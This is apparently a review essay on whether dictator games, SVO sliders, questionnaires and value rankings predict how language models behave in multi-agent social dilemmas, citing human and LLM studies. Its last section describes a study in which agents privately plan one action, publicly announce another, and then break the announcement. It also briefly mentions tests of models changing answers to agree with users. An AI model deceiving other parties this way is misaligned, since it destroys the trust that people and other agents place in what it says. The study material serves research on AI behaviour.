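# How well individual measures of social preference predict the way language models play in groups

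## The forecasting problem and what human studies led people to expect

An agent's social preference is the weight its choices give to other parties' outcomes relative to its own. Psychologists and economists have studied social preferences in people since the 1960s, mostly by having them divide small sums of money. Evaluators now give the same tasks to language models. The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. It is a one-shot game, meaning that it is played only once, so no one can respond in a later round.

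Suppose a model splits money evenly every time, and a company wants to run it for ten rounds alongside five other agents, with a shared budget that each agent can add to or draw from. What can the company infer from the even splits about how the model will behave in the group? In people, it is fairly well established that the most heavily studied measure of social preference predicts cooperation only weakly. If a forecaster sees two strangers' scores and bets that the higher scorer will cooperate more, the bet will be right a little under six times in ten.

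### Social dilemmas and the games built on them

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. Experimenters turn these situations into games with fixed rules and payoffs.

In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally among them. *The determinants of trust*, a survey in six OECD countries, used a version with four players, 10 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with 16, compared with 10 if nobody pays. If three pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing, the fourth ends up with 22 and the others with 12.

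In a common-pool resource game, which psychologists also call a commons dilemma, players draw from a shared stock that regrows if they leave enough of it and collapses otherwise. For example, five fishers share a lake of 100 fish, and whatever remains after each season doubles before the next, up to 100. They can each catch 10 fish every season indefinitely, because the 50 they leave grow back to 100. If they each catch 20, they double their catch for one season but leave no fish for the next.

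In a collective-risk game, players risk losing the money they kept unless their combined contributions reach a target. In the original experiment, described and repeated in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six people started with €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120, with each person contributing €0, €2 or €4 per round. Groups that fell short had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the condition. Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk was 90%.

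Game theorists analyse these games by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the public goods game above, each unit a player pays in returns 0.4 units to that player. Someone who cares only about money therefore pays nothing, whatever the others do. If every player is like this, the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay.

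In the collective-risk game, a selfish player's best choice depends on the risk and on what the others give. If we treat each player's total over the ten rounds as one choice and the other five players give €20 each, the sixth can give €20 and keep €20 for certain. At a 90% risk, giving nothing leaves a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Everyone giving €20 is therefore an equilibrium even among purely selfish players. Nobody giving anything is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach the €120 target alone. At a 10% risk, giving nothing while the others give €20 is worth €36 on average, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. The same selfish agent could give its full share in one version and nothing in the other, so cooperation in a group is poor evidence of social preference unless we know which equilibria the rules allow.

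Repeated games complicate this further, because the same players go through several rounds with earlier moves visible and can reward and punish each other. If everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in it, hence none to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This is the standard prediction for the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side either cooperates or defects, and defecting earns a player more whatever the other does. Yet *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* recounts that people often reach high cooperation through reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat, which means copying the other player's last move. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium even for selfish players.

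### What a forecast can be about

The company with the six agents might want to predict one agent's action, such as how much it will pay in during round four after two of the others have stopped paying. It might want to rank three candidate models by how cooperative they are so it can choose the most cooperative one. Or it might care only about the group's outcome, meaning whether any budget is left after round ten.

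Accuracy on one of these does not guarantee accuracy on another. A ranking can be right while every predicted amount is wrong. For example, the most cooperative of three models may still drain the budget. Where success depends on a threshold, small errors about individuals can become large errors about the group. If six players in the collective-risk game each give €19 instead of an expected €20, they collect €114 and miss the target. (The rules above allow only even amounts, so these figures are only illustrative.)

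A group forecast can also be accurate without any knowledge of the members. Houser and Kurzban (2003), in *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, note that people in a standard public goods game with changing partners contribute about half of what they hold at first and around 10% after ten rounds. Anyone who forecasts decline for every such group will mostly be right, so an individual test is useful only if it predicts more accurately than that forecast.

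Most of the human evidence consists of correlations across people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely people's relative standing on one score matches their relative standing on another. It is direct evidence of how people rank, but only indirect evidence of how they act or what happens to a group.

### What the human studies found

Tests borrowed from psychology are practical to use with language models. A dictator game consists of a few lines of text and numbers, so a model can take it as readily as a person can, and decades of human results exist for comparison. A better reason to use these games is that people behave consistently enough in them for a test to be worth giving. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) reviews research in which people's behaviour in a game correlates at around .70 to .80 with their behaviour in the same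 game on another occasion, but at about .40 with their behaviour in a different game.

Much of the work on prediction uses social value orientation (SVO). A participant chooses between ways of splitting money with another person, and the researcher converts the choices into an angle, with a larger angle showing more weight on the other person's payoff. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of .30 between SVO and cooperation. The correlation was .29 in give-some games, where players contribute as in a public goods game, and .22 in take-some games, where they harvest from a common stock. SVO did not matter more in one-shot games than in repeated ones, although Balliet and his co-authors had expected it to. This is mildly encouraging for using a single SVO measurement to forecast play over ten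 rounds.

Thielmann and colleagues later pooled 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six games. SVO had the strongest link with prosocial behaviour of any trait, with an average correlation of .26 across 248 samples and nearly 43,000 people. If both scores follow bell curves, this correlation gives a 58% chance of correctly picking the more prosocial of two people from their SVO scores. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation for a new study should fall, ran from about zero to .53, so SVO might be useless or fairly informative in an unfamiliar setting.

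The rules of the game account for some of that spread. Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait shows in behaviour only where the situation allows it to. SVO concerns willingness to gain at someone else's expense, so it should predict behaviour where one player can exploit another. It correlated at .40 with the amount returned in a trust game, where one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. The correlation was .32 for dictator giving and .28 for social dilemmas. But SVO had essentially no relation (−.03) to whether people accepted an offer in the ultimatum game, where refusing leaves both sides with nothing and the responder has nobody to exploit. Within the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, SVO predicted behaviour better where the players' interests conflicted more sharply. A forecaster therefore needs to know the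 rules of the group game before relying on an SVO score.

Even .26 may overstate how well SVO predicts behavior. SVO tasks are themselves hypothetical games about dividing money, and Thielmann and colleagues warn that this resemblance probably explains part of the correlation. The evidence on whether payment matters is mixed. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of .39 when participants played for nothing and .23 when they played for real money. Thielmann and colleagues found that payment made a difference only for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, not for SVO. If Balliet and colleagues are right, hypothetical choices predict other hypothetical choices best, and a strong correlation between two unpaid tasks may shrink once something is at stake.

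*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) also qualifies the result on repetition. It compared people's giving in a dictator game with their play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with some noise. Generous givers cooperated more when the payoffs allowed no cooperative equilibrium, but the correlation disappeared when cooperation was an equilibrium. The paper concludes that people cooperate in such games mainly to maximise their own long-term payoff. Cooperation over many rounds may therefore reflect patience, which a dictator game does not measure, rather than kindness.

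Better measurement might close the gap. A single choice is a noisy sample of a person's behaviour, and averaging several should cancel some of the noise. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues tested this on 178 Belgian students in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (2020). Each student took an SVO test and played eight one-shot variants of each of three games, with no feedback between them. The researchers compared the choices with twelve self-reported measures of everyday prosocial behaviour, such as volunteering, donating and recycling. The table gives the correlations at each level of averaging; an SVO score already combines six choices, so it has no single-choice figure.

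| Measure | One game choice, one behaviour | Averaged choices, one behaviour | Averaged choices, combined behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | .11 | .17 | .28 |
| Public goods game | .15 | .17 | .28 |
| Commons dilemma | .07 | .08 | .12 |
| SVO | n/a | .20 | .35 |

Averaging helped the prisoner's dilemma most, probably because a single yes-or-no choice carries so little information. Combining the twelve behaviours also helped, so part of the weakness in earlier studies came from the outcome researchers were trying to predict. The commons dilemma remained a poor predictor throughout. Its eight variants agreed very closely (a reliability of .93, where 1 is perfect), yet the averaged score had no statistically significant relation to the combined behaviours. Haesevoets and colleagues suggest that their students, who left 68% of the common pool untouched, were too cooperative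 in this game for differences to show. The study concerns daily life as people report it, not play in groups, so its figures don't transfer directly to the company's problem. Its finding that a highly repeatable score can predict almost nothing does apply there.

None of these correlations concerns group outcomes, which Houser and Kurzban studied directly with 84 participants in groups of four. Each player divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. After the opening contributions, one player at a time saw the group total and could revise their own amount, until the game stopped at a random point. Houser and Kurzban used these revisions to sort people into types. About 63% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, 20% were free-riders, who gave little whatever others gave, and 13% were unconditional cooperators, who gave generously whatever others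 gave. Free-riders scored 0, conditional cooperators 1 and unconditional cooperators 2, and a group's score was the sum of its members' scores.

Each extra point was associated with about 20 more tokens in the final pot, out of a possible 200. The relation held in later games that Houser and Kurzban had set aside as a check. So individual measurements can predict how a group will do, at least among people. But these measurements came from the same game as the outcome and drew on dozens of responses to what other players had done, which is very different from measuring how someone splits money once in private. The types also weren't entirely fixed, since the free-riders followed other players' contributions much more closely in the later games than before.

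### What has to be true of a language model

Applying these tests to language models assumes that a model has a stable disposition, meaning a weighting of its own and others' outcomes that persists across prompts. It also assumes that the model's behavior in both the test and the group game reflects this disposition.

Retest figures support the assumption of stability for people, but a model's stability needs its own evidence, and early experience gives some cause for doubt. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had a single model play all five settlers in Port of Mars, a collective-risk game about a Martian colony, with only the prompts differing between players. The players often behaved inconsistently from round to round without a full history of the game, but tended to forget the rules when given one. To get steady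 play, the researchers had to carry summaries and written plans forward. Their use of SVO relies on what they call algorithmic fidelity, meaning that patterns linking attitudes and behaviour inside a model mirror those in human populations. They could check only two of the four conditions proposed for it.

The assumption that the test and the game express the same thing is questionable even for people. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) came to doubt that all games of this kind bring out the conflict between self-interest and concern for others, and the weak results for the commons dilemma five years later are consistent with this. Slumbers and colleagues point out that a language model has no natural analogue of reward, so it is unclear what a sum of money in a prompt stands for. They also worry that training data includes a large literature on social dilemmas, and they chose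 the game Port of Mars partly because little had been written about it. Much more has been written about the dictator game, so a model could reproduce a fair split from its training data without weighing anyone's outcome, and an evaluator who sees only the even split could not tell.

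## Measuring a model with one-shot choices

The two main choice measures are the dictator game and a six-item SVO test called the slider. Both are quick to run.

### Running a dictator game

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) told eight models that they had $10 to distribute between themselves and another participant. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of this request by hand and sent each one ten times, for up to 100 answers per model. Each request followed a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's text. The default was "You are a helpful assistant."

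The score is the average share given away across usable answers. This excludes refusals and garbled answers, which sometimes make up most of the data. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) ran 10,000 trials with randomly drawn personas on each of ten models and kept only those in which the model had worked out both players' payoffs correctly. Llama 3.1 70B passed this check about 96% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B about 5%. An average over that 5% is weak evidence of how the smaller model usually answers.

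The human benchmark comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, in which people playing the dictator game gave away 28% of the money on average. Individual choices varied widely. Ma recounts that about 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half and 5% give everything.

### Running the SVO slider

*Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to give the SVO slider to language models. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) is the clearest recent account. In it, Saponara, Abels and colleagues mainly study the effect of writing an SVO profile into the prompt, but they also tested eight models without one. Each of the six items lists nine ways to allocate points between "you" and another participant, and the model must return a number from 1 to 9.

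Within an item, the options move in nearly equal steps from one end to the other. The table shows both ends of each item and the choices that two simple rules would produce. The model's own points come first. Every option in item 5 gives the chooser 85, so a selfish chooser could pick any of them, and the last column lists the one that gives the other person the most.

| Item | First option | Last option | Most equal option | Most for self |
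|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 | 100, 50 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 | 85, 15 |
| 5 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 |
| Mean | 78.3, 66.7 | 81.7, 58.3 | 82.2, 74.7 | 92.5, 55.8 |
| Angle | 30.5° | 14.7° | 37.5° | 7.8° |

The formula for the angle is

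angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)).

Someone who always picks the most equal option keeps 493 points over the six items, a mean of 82.17, and gives 448, a mean of 74.67. Subtracting 50 from each mean leaves 32.17 and 24.67. Dividing 24.67 by 32.17 gives 0.767, which is the tangent of a 37.5° angle.

Angles above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. In the human sample that Saponara and colleagues used for comparison, the most common angles were 35°, 37° and 8°. The rules in the table may explain why. Picking the most equal option gives 37° after rounding, and taking the most for oneself gives 8°. Moving the choice on item 4 by one step, from (63, 68) to (68, 58), changes the angle from 37° to 35°.

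### From token probabilities to a distribution of angles

A person who takes the slider once gets one angle. With some models, a tester can see how likely every possible angle was.

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and they draw each token from a probability distribution. If the only permitted answers are the digits 1 to 9, the probabilities of those nine tokens are the probabilities of the nine choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which an agent picks the option with the highest sum of a fixed score and some random noise. The probability of token i is

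P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T),

where u is the score that the model computes for each token, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of noise. Suppose a model puts 60% on one split and 40% on another at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at zero the model always picks the first.

Saponara and colleagues took the model's probabilities for each item and rescaled them so that the valid options summed to one. Six items with nine options each allow 531,441 combinations. The researchers multiplied the six probabilities to get the probability of each combination and used the formula to get its angle. They then rounded the angles to the nearest degree and added up the probabilities of combinations with the same rounded angle. For example, if a model always picks the most equal option except on item 4, where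 it has a 10% chance of choosing (68, 58), its distribution is 90% at 37° and 10% at 35°.

This is more informative than an average. A mean of about 23° could come from a model that always scores near the boundary between individualistic and prosocial, or from one that is equally likely to score 8° or 37°. These two models would behave very differently in a group.

The method treats the six choices as independent, and the researchers could see only the five most likely tokens for each answer. It also requires the model to answer immediately. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that when a model reasons first, its answer depends on the reasoning it happens to generate. The tester then has to ask such a model the same question many times and count the answers, as Buchanan and Foster did for models whose internal scores are hidden.

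### What models score

Models have looked fairly generous from the start. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) tested eight early models in dictator-type games and found that most did not simply maximise their own payoff. Li and Shirado (2025) provide some of the most useful figures in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, because they ran 100 dictator games on each of four models and on each model's reasoning counterpart. The table shows the average share given away, with the standard deviation across trials in brackets.

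| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 49.6% (4.0) | 42.0% (18.3) |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 47.3% (10.2) | 29.7% (18.8) |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 48.8% (4.3) | 27.6% (4.2) |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 41.0% (9.6) | 32.1% (5.4) |

Without reasoning, these models gave 13 to 22 percentage points more than the human average. Other studies found similar generosity. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4%, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 in all 100 trials. The models that Einwiller and colleagues tested also mostly split the money evenly, and when they didn't, they usually gave more than half,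 with Qwen2.5 7B the main exception. A literature review in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports the same tendency towards fairness and cooperation across several families of games.

With reasoning, some models' averages come close to the human one, but a matching average doesn't imply human-like behaviour. DeepSeek-R1's average of 27.6% is almost exactly the human figure, but its standard deviation is only about four points. It repeatedly gave roughly a quarter of the money, which hardly any group of people would do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether the averages of 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) fell reliably within five points of 28%, and none did.

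Whether a model shares more or less than people can also depend on the details of the task. In the sharing task from *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared less than people in one condition and more in another.

On the slider, by contrast, the eight models that Saponara and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, don't look more generous than people. Their mean angles all fell between 8° and 37°, the range spanned by the human peaks. Most of the dictator results come from older models, so it is hard to tell whether the measure or the models account for the difference.

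### How far the scores move

Reasoning has one of the largest effects on dictator giving. All four developers' models gave less with it, by 8 to 21 points. The Anthropic row compares the same model with and without reasoning, but the other three rows compare separately trained models, so some of their drop may come from training. Reasoning also changes how the models rank. DeepSeek's model is the second most generous of the four without reasoning and the least generous with it, so a company that tested one mode and deployed the other could pick the wrong model.

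Wording matters a great deal for some models and very little for others. Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit of money, using eight versions of each. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split almost throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices varied a lot, and it gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous. Short system prompts made little difference to most models, but the long one that DeepSeek uses in its own product made several models more generous, including some from other companies.

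A single word can matter more if it describes the decision-maker. Zhang and colleagues found that describing a persona as "selfish" cut Llama's giving from 46.4% to 22.1%, while "generous" raised it only to 49.1%. The word gives the model information about how to behave, so this shift isn't really a failure of reliability. Bin Tareaf distinguishes changes to the information a model receives from changes to how the same information is presented. Across his games, the first kind produced a significant shift in 56 of 111 comparisons and the second in only 8 of 71. A few changes in presentation do have very large effects, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

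Option order can distort scores on the slider in particular. In the table of items above, a model that always answers "1", whatever the payoffs, scores 30.5° and counts as prosocial, while one that always answers "9" scores 14.7° and counts as individualistic. When Saponara and colleagues reversed the options, the average angle fell, as we would expect if models lean towards the first option. They didn't establish that this was the cause, and GPT-5.4's angle rose. They also changed the model's role from a participant making its own choice to an expert predicting what a participant would choose. Most models' scores shifted only slightly, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial.

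Even listing the options can change the result. Wang and colleagues gave four models five decisions, including dictator giving, and compared free answers with choices from 21 listed amounts. The format significantly changed 11 of the 20 results. They recommend open-ended answers where possible, but the slider requires a choice from nine listed options.

Temperature seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between settings. Ma found that higher temperatures went with more giving in Llama models and less in GPT-4o, but thought the practical effect was probably small. A small effect makes sense for models that give half almost every time, since their choices have little variation for temperature to magnify.

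The evidence on prompt language comes from a dilemma game, not from dictator giving. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that cooperation levels differed substantially between prompt languages. Within every model, the effect of changing the stakes on cooperation also differed between languages, by a factor of about two. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the goal differently from the others, so the translation may be responsible rather than the language itself.

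### What unstable scores do to a forecast

Changing a comma or the way a currency is abbreviated in a prompt doesn't affect who gets what. If such a change alters a model's score, the difference doesn't reflect a social preference, and there is no reason to expect it to reappear in a group game with a different prompt.

The usual formula for measurement error shows how much using a single wording can weaken a correlation. Suppose wording adds as much variance to the scores as the differences between the models' underlying averages do. A test with one wording then has a reliability of 0.5, which shrinks any correlation with behaviour to about 71% of its true size. A true correlation of 0.60 between generosity and cooperation would appear as 0.42. Averaging over ten wordings raises the reliability to 0.91 and the observed correlation to 0.57.

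Averaging helps rank models by how they behave across prompts in general. It is less useful to the company with six agents and a shared budget, which will run one particular prompt with its own rules, history of earlier rounds and phrasing. If a model's giving ranges from 30% to 50% across ten equivalent wordings, its giving under an eleventh could easily fall anywhere in that range. A forecast for a new prompt should be at least that uncertain, even before accounting for the other players in the group game.

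A model's choices can also be very consistent within one format and still change between formats. Wang and colleagues had models divide 100 points between themselves and another player 25 times, at varying exchange rates, and computed an index that equals 1 if the choices are consistent with maximising some fixed preference. GPT-4o scored .994 and DeepSeek-V3 .999, compared with .860 to .967 for people in similar experiments. Yet both models' answers to other games depended on the answer format. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models without reasoning often failed basic tests of consistent choice, and they argue against using such models in economic games at all. The near-perfect scores above suggest that this is too sweeping, but they aren't evidence that a preference will hold under a new prompt.

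A careful tester therefore uses several wordings, reverses the order of any options, and repeats each version enough times to separate random variation from the effect of wording. Ten wordings sent ten times each are much more useful than one wording sent 100 times, which gives a precise result for only one prompt. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 40 alternative versions of each game, with the payoffs unchanged. ChatGPT wrote nearly all of them. Einwiller and colleagues distrust this practice because it is hard to be sure that generated rewrites are neutral. Having a model write the 40 versions and a person check them seems like a reasonable compromise.

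The tester should then report the average, the spread across wordings and the proportion of unusable answers. Wang and colleagues recommend default settings and no persona, which is sensible for comparing models with people. For a forecast, it is better to use the system prompt, language and reasoning mode that the deployed agents will have.

### When every model gets the same score

Even a perfectly stable measure can't rank models that all give the same answer. Without reasoning, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave between 47.3% and 49.6% in Li and Shirado's dictator games. This is usually called a ceiling problem, although the rules allow a model to give more than half. The answers cluster near the even split. Similarly, nearly all the Belgian students in the commons dilemma were too cooperative for their differences to show.

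The models do differ in other games. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in the same study, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 3, even though their giving in the dictator game differed by less than one percentage point. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A company that chose between such models by how evenly they split would be choosing more or less at random.

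The slider can have the same problem if the tester reports only categories. The prosocial band is almost 35 degrees wide. It includes a model that always picks the most equal option, which scores 37.5°, and a model that always maximises total points, which scores 45° if it splits item 1 evenly. On item 4 the first takes (63, 68) and the second takes (50, 100), so the second gives up 13 points to raise the total by 19. The tester can preserve some of this difference by reporting the angle, and all of it by reporting the six choices.

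Zhang and colleagues also used dictator games in which each unit given away became either a quarter of a unit or four units for the recipient. A model that splits everything evenly by default would give half in both versions, while one that favors a larger total payoff would give much more when each unit is quadrupled. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences from a battery of elicitation tasks.

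## Asking models what they value and what they intend to do

A tester can question a model directly instead of setting up a money game. Trait questionnaires cover what the model is generally like, for example whether it is considerate. In a value ranking, the model states which of two principles or outcomes it prefers, but isn't given a decision to make. For a stated intention, the model reports what it is about to do, such as how much it will pay into the shared budget this round. Stated intentions have predicted behaviour much better than traits or values, but mostly when the model's answer was still in its context as it acted.

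### Trait questionnaires

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models two questionnaires that psychologists had developed for people: the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which measures self-control. Models trained to follow instructions gave good results by the usual standards for a questionnaire. Their scores varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation than those of the same models before that training. Their traits also went together roughly as they do in people, with more conscientious models reporting more self-control and more neurotic ones reporting less.

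The researchers then gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks where people's traits predict their behavior. A card game measured risk-taking, and a word-association test measured social bias. Factual questions measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same when it reviewed its answer. Moral dilemmas measured whether it would change its answer to agree with a user. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

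A few large models did better. Counting every link, significant or not, 64% were in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. Because the study tested 12 models, one high score is only weak evidence that Qwen is an exception. The figure for agreeableness, the trait closest to social preference, was 62%, which could also be due to chance. None of the tasks involved dividing money or cooperating, so the study bears on social preference only indirectly.

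*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared self-reported altruism with altruistic choices. Each of 24 models rated its agreement with 15 statements about altruism and chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 scenarios, three times each. A pilot also offered a balanced option, which every model chose every time, much as models in the dictator game settle on an even split. The main study left that option out.

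The average self-rating was 77.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference overconfidence, but that reading is hard to support because a score of 77.5 on an agreement scale isn't a prediction of being generous 77.5% of the time. Scenarios that required a larger sacrifice to be generous would also widen the gap, even if the models stayed the same.

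The correlation between the two measures, which is more useful to a forecaster, was .36, with a 95% confidence interval from −.04 to .66. If we convert this in the same way as the human SVO correlation, the model with the higher self-rating should be the more generous of two models about 62% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 73%. The questionnaire could therefore be worthless, or it could work considerably better than SVO does in people. The scenarios also told the model that it was advising a friend, so its choices show what it recommends to someone else when it has nothing of its own at stake.

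Questionnaires written for people may suit language models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested a questionnaire built instead around traits that appear in language models' own behaviour. It was internally reliable, but its scores barely correlated with human raters' judgements of the same models' responses. On one trait related to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. Checking the questionnaire only against ratings by language models would therefore have made it appear to work.

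Self-reports can fail to predict behaviour even when the behavioural tasks are closely related to the questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its scenarios from the questionnaire statements. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports frequently failed to predict how the models would rank in those scenarios.

### Value rankings

A value ranking at least requires a model to choose between values. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorsed in general with the ones they followed in specific situations. They asked each general question in ten wordings and counted how often the model endorsed the principle and how often its choices in concrete scenarios fitted it. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 50% of the time, the deviation is 0.4.

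GPT-4.1's average deviation was 0.20 for fairness principles and 0.62 for reciprocity principles. Gemini 2.0 Flash's averages were 0.25 and 0.29. A large deviation on reciprocity would make repeated games harder to forecast, because they depend so much on how players respond to each other. But the averages cover only five fairness questions and four reciprocity questions, and not every deviation is an inconsistency. In one of the moral items, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the scenarios involves sacrificing two. A model could reasonably answer yes to the general question and no to that scenario.

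The size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends heavily on which answers the tester allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, for each of 24 models. It based the stated ranking on direct comparisons between pairs of values, and the revealed ranking on 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions favoured different values. It then computed the correlation between the two rankings.

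When the models had to pick a side in both the stated-preference task and the dilemmas, the correlations between the two varied widely. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the stated-preference task only, the correlations rose markedly, from about .2 to .7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give these answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

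The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings. In the stated task, this removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view and a forced answer would have been mostly noise. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral almost every time, which left few decisions for ranking their values. If a model is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, the tester has to rank 16 values using 60 decisions. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's values guide its choices.

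For a group game, it makes sense to allow neutral answers when asking a model what it prefers and to force a choice when testing what it does, because a player in a public goods game has to choose an amount to contribute, even if that amount is zero. The tester should also report how often the model was neutral, since answers that are neutral on nearly every pair don't provide a ranking to forecast with. In the stated task, the rate of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%.

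Even a ranking with almost no noise may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They used these choices to estimate a number for each outcome, called its utility. The larger the difference between two outcomes' utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the one with the higher utility. The estimates predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to make them.

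Zhou and Ackerman then offered the outcomes as rewards. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges who couldn't see the rewards preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

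The models had room to improve, and the judges could see improvement. Entries written with an added instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The consequences of winning could also change the quality of the work. When winning would fund something the researchers had picked as harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. But the models' own rankings didn't predict how consequences would change the quality of their work.

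The 94.4% figure therefore measures how well choices predict other choices of the same kind. Slumbers and colleagues doubted that a sum of money in a prompt means anything like a reward to a model, and these results give that doubt some support. (Some models can likewise answer questions about a game's payoffs correctly without acting on the answers.) But writing quality is a demanding test. Deciding how much to pay into a pot is a choice between outcomes, more like the ranking task than like writing a better essay, so the rankings might still predict contributions. The study shows that we can't assume they do just because they are consistent.

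### Plans, announcements and moves

Predicting a model's next move from what it says it will do requires much less inference than predicting it from the values it states. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six different games for ten rounds. Each round had three stages. First, each agent wrote a private plan covering the action it intended to take, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then took turns publicly announcing their intended actions, and each could see the earlier announcements. Finally, after seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its real action. There was no penalty for making an announcement or for acting differently from it.

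After each round, the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. They then rated how much they trusted each other agent, and these ratings went into the prompt for the next plan. An agent breaks its announcement if it acts differently from what it announced. The researchers count the breach as planned if the agent's private plan already contained both the false announcement and the action that followed.

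The results below are for self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of moves that matched the public announcement, and the second is the percentage that matched the private plan. Both are sums of the categories of honest and dishonest moves that Shi and colleagues report.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
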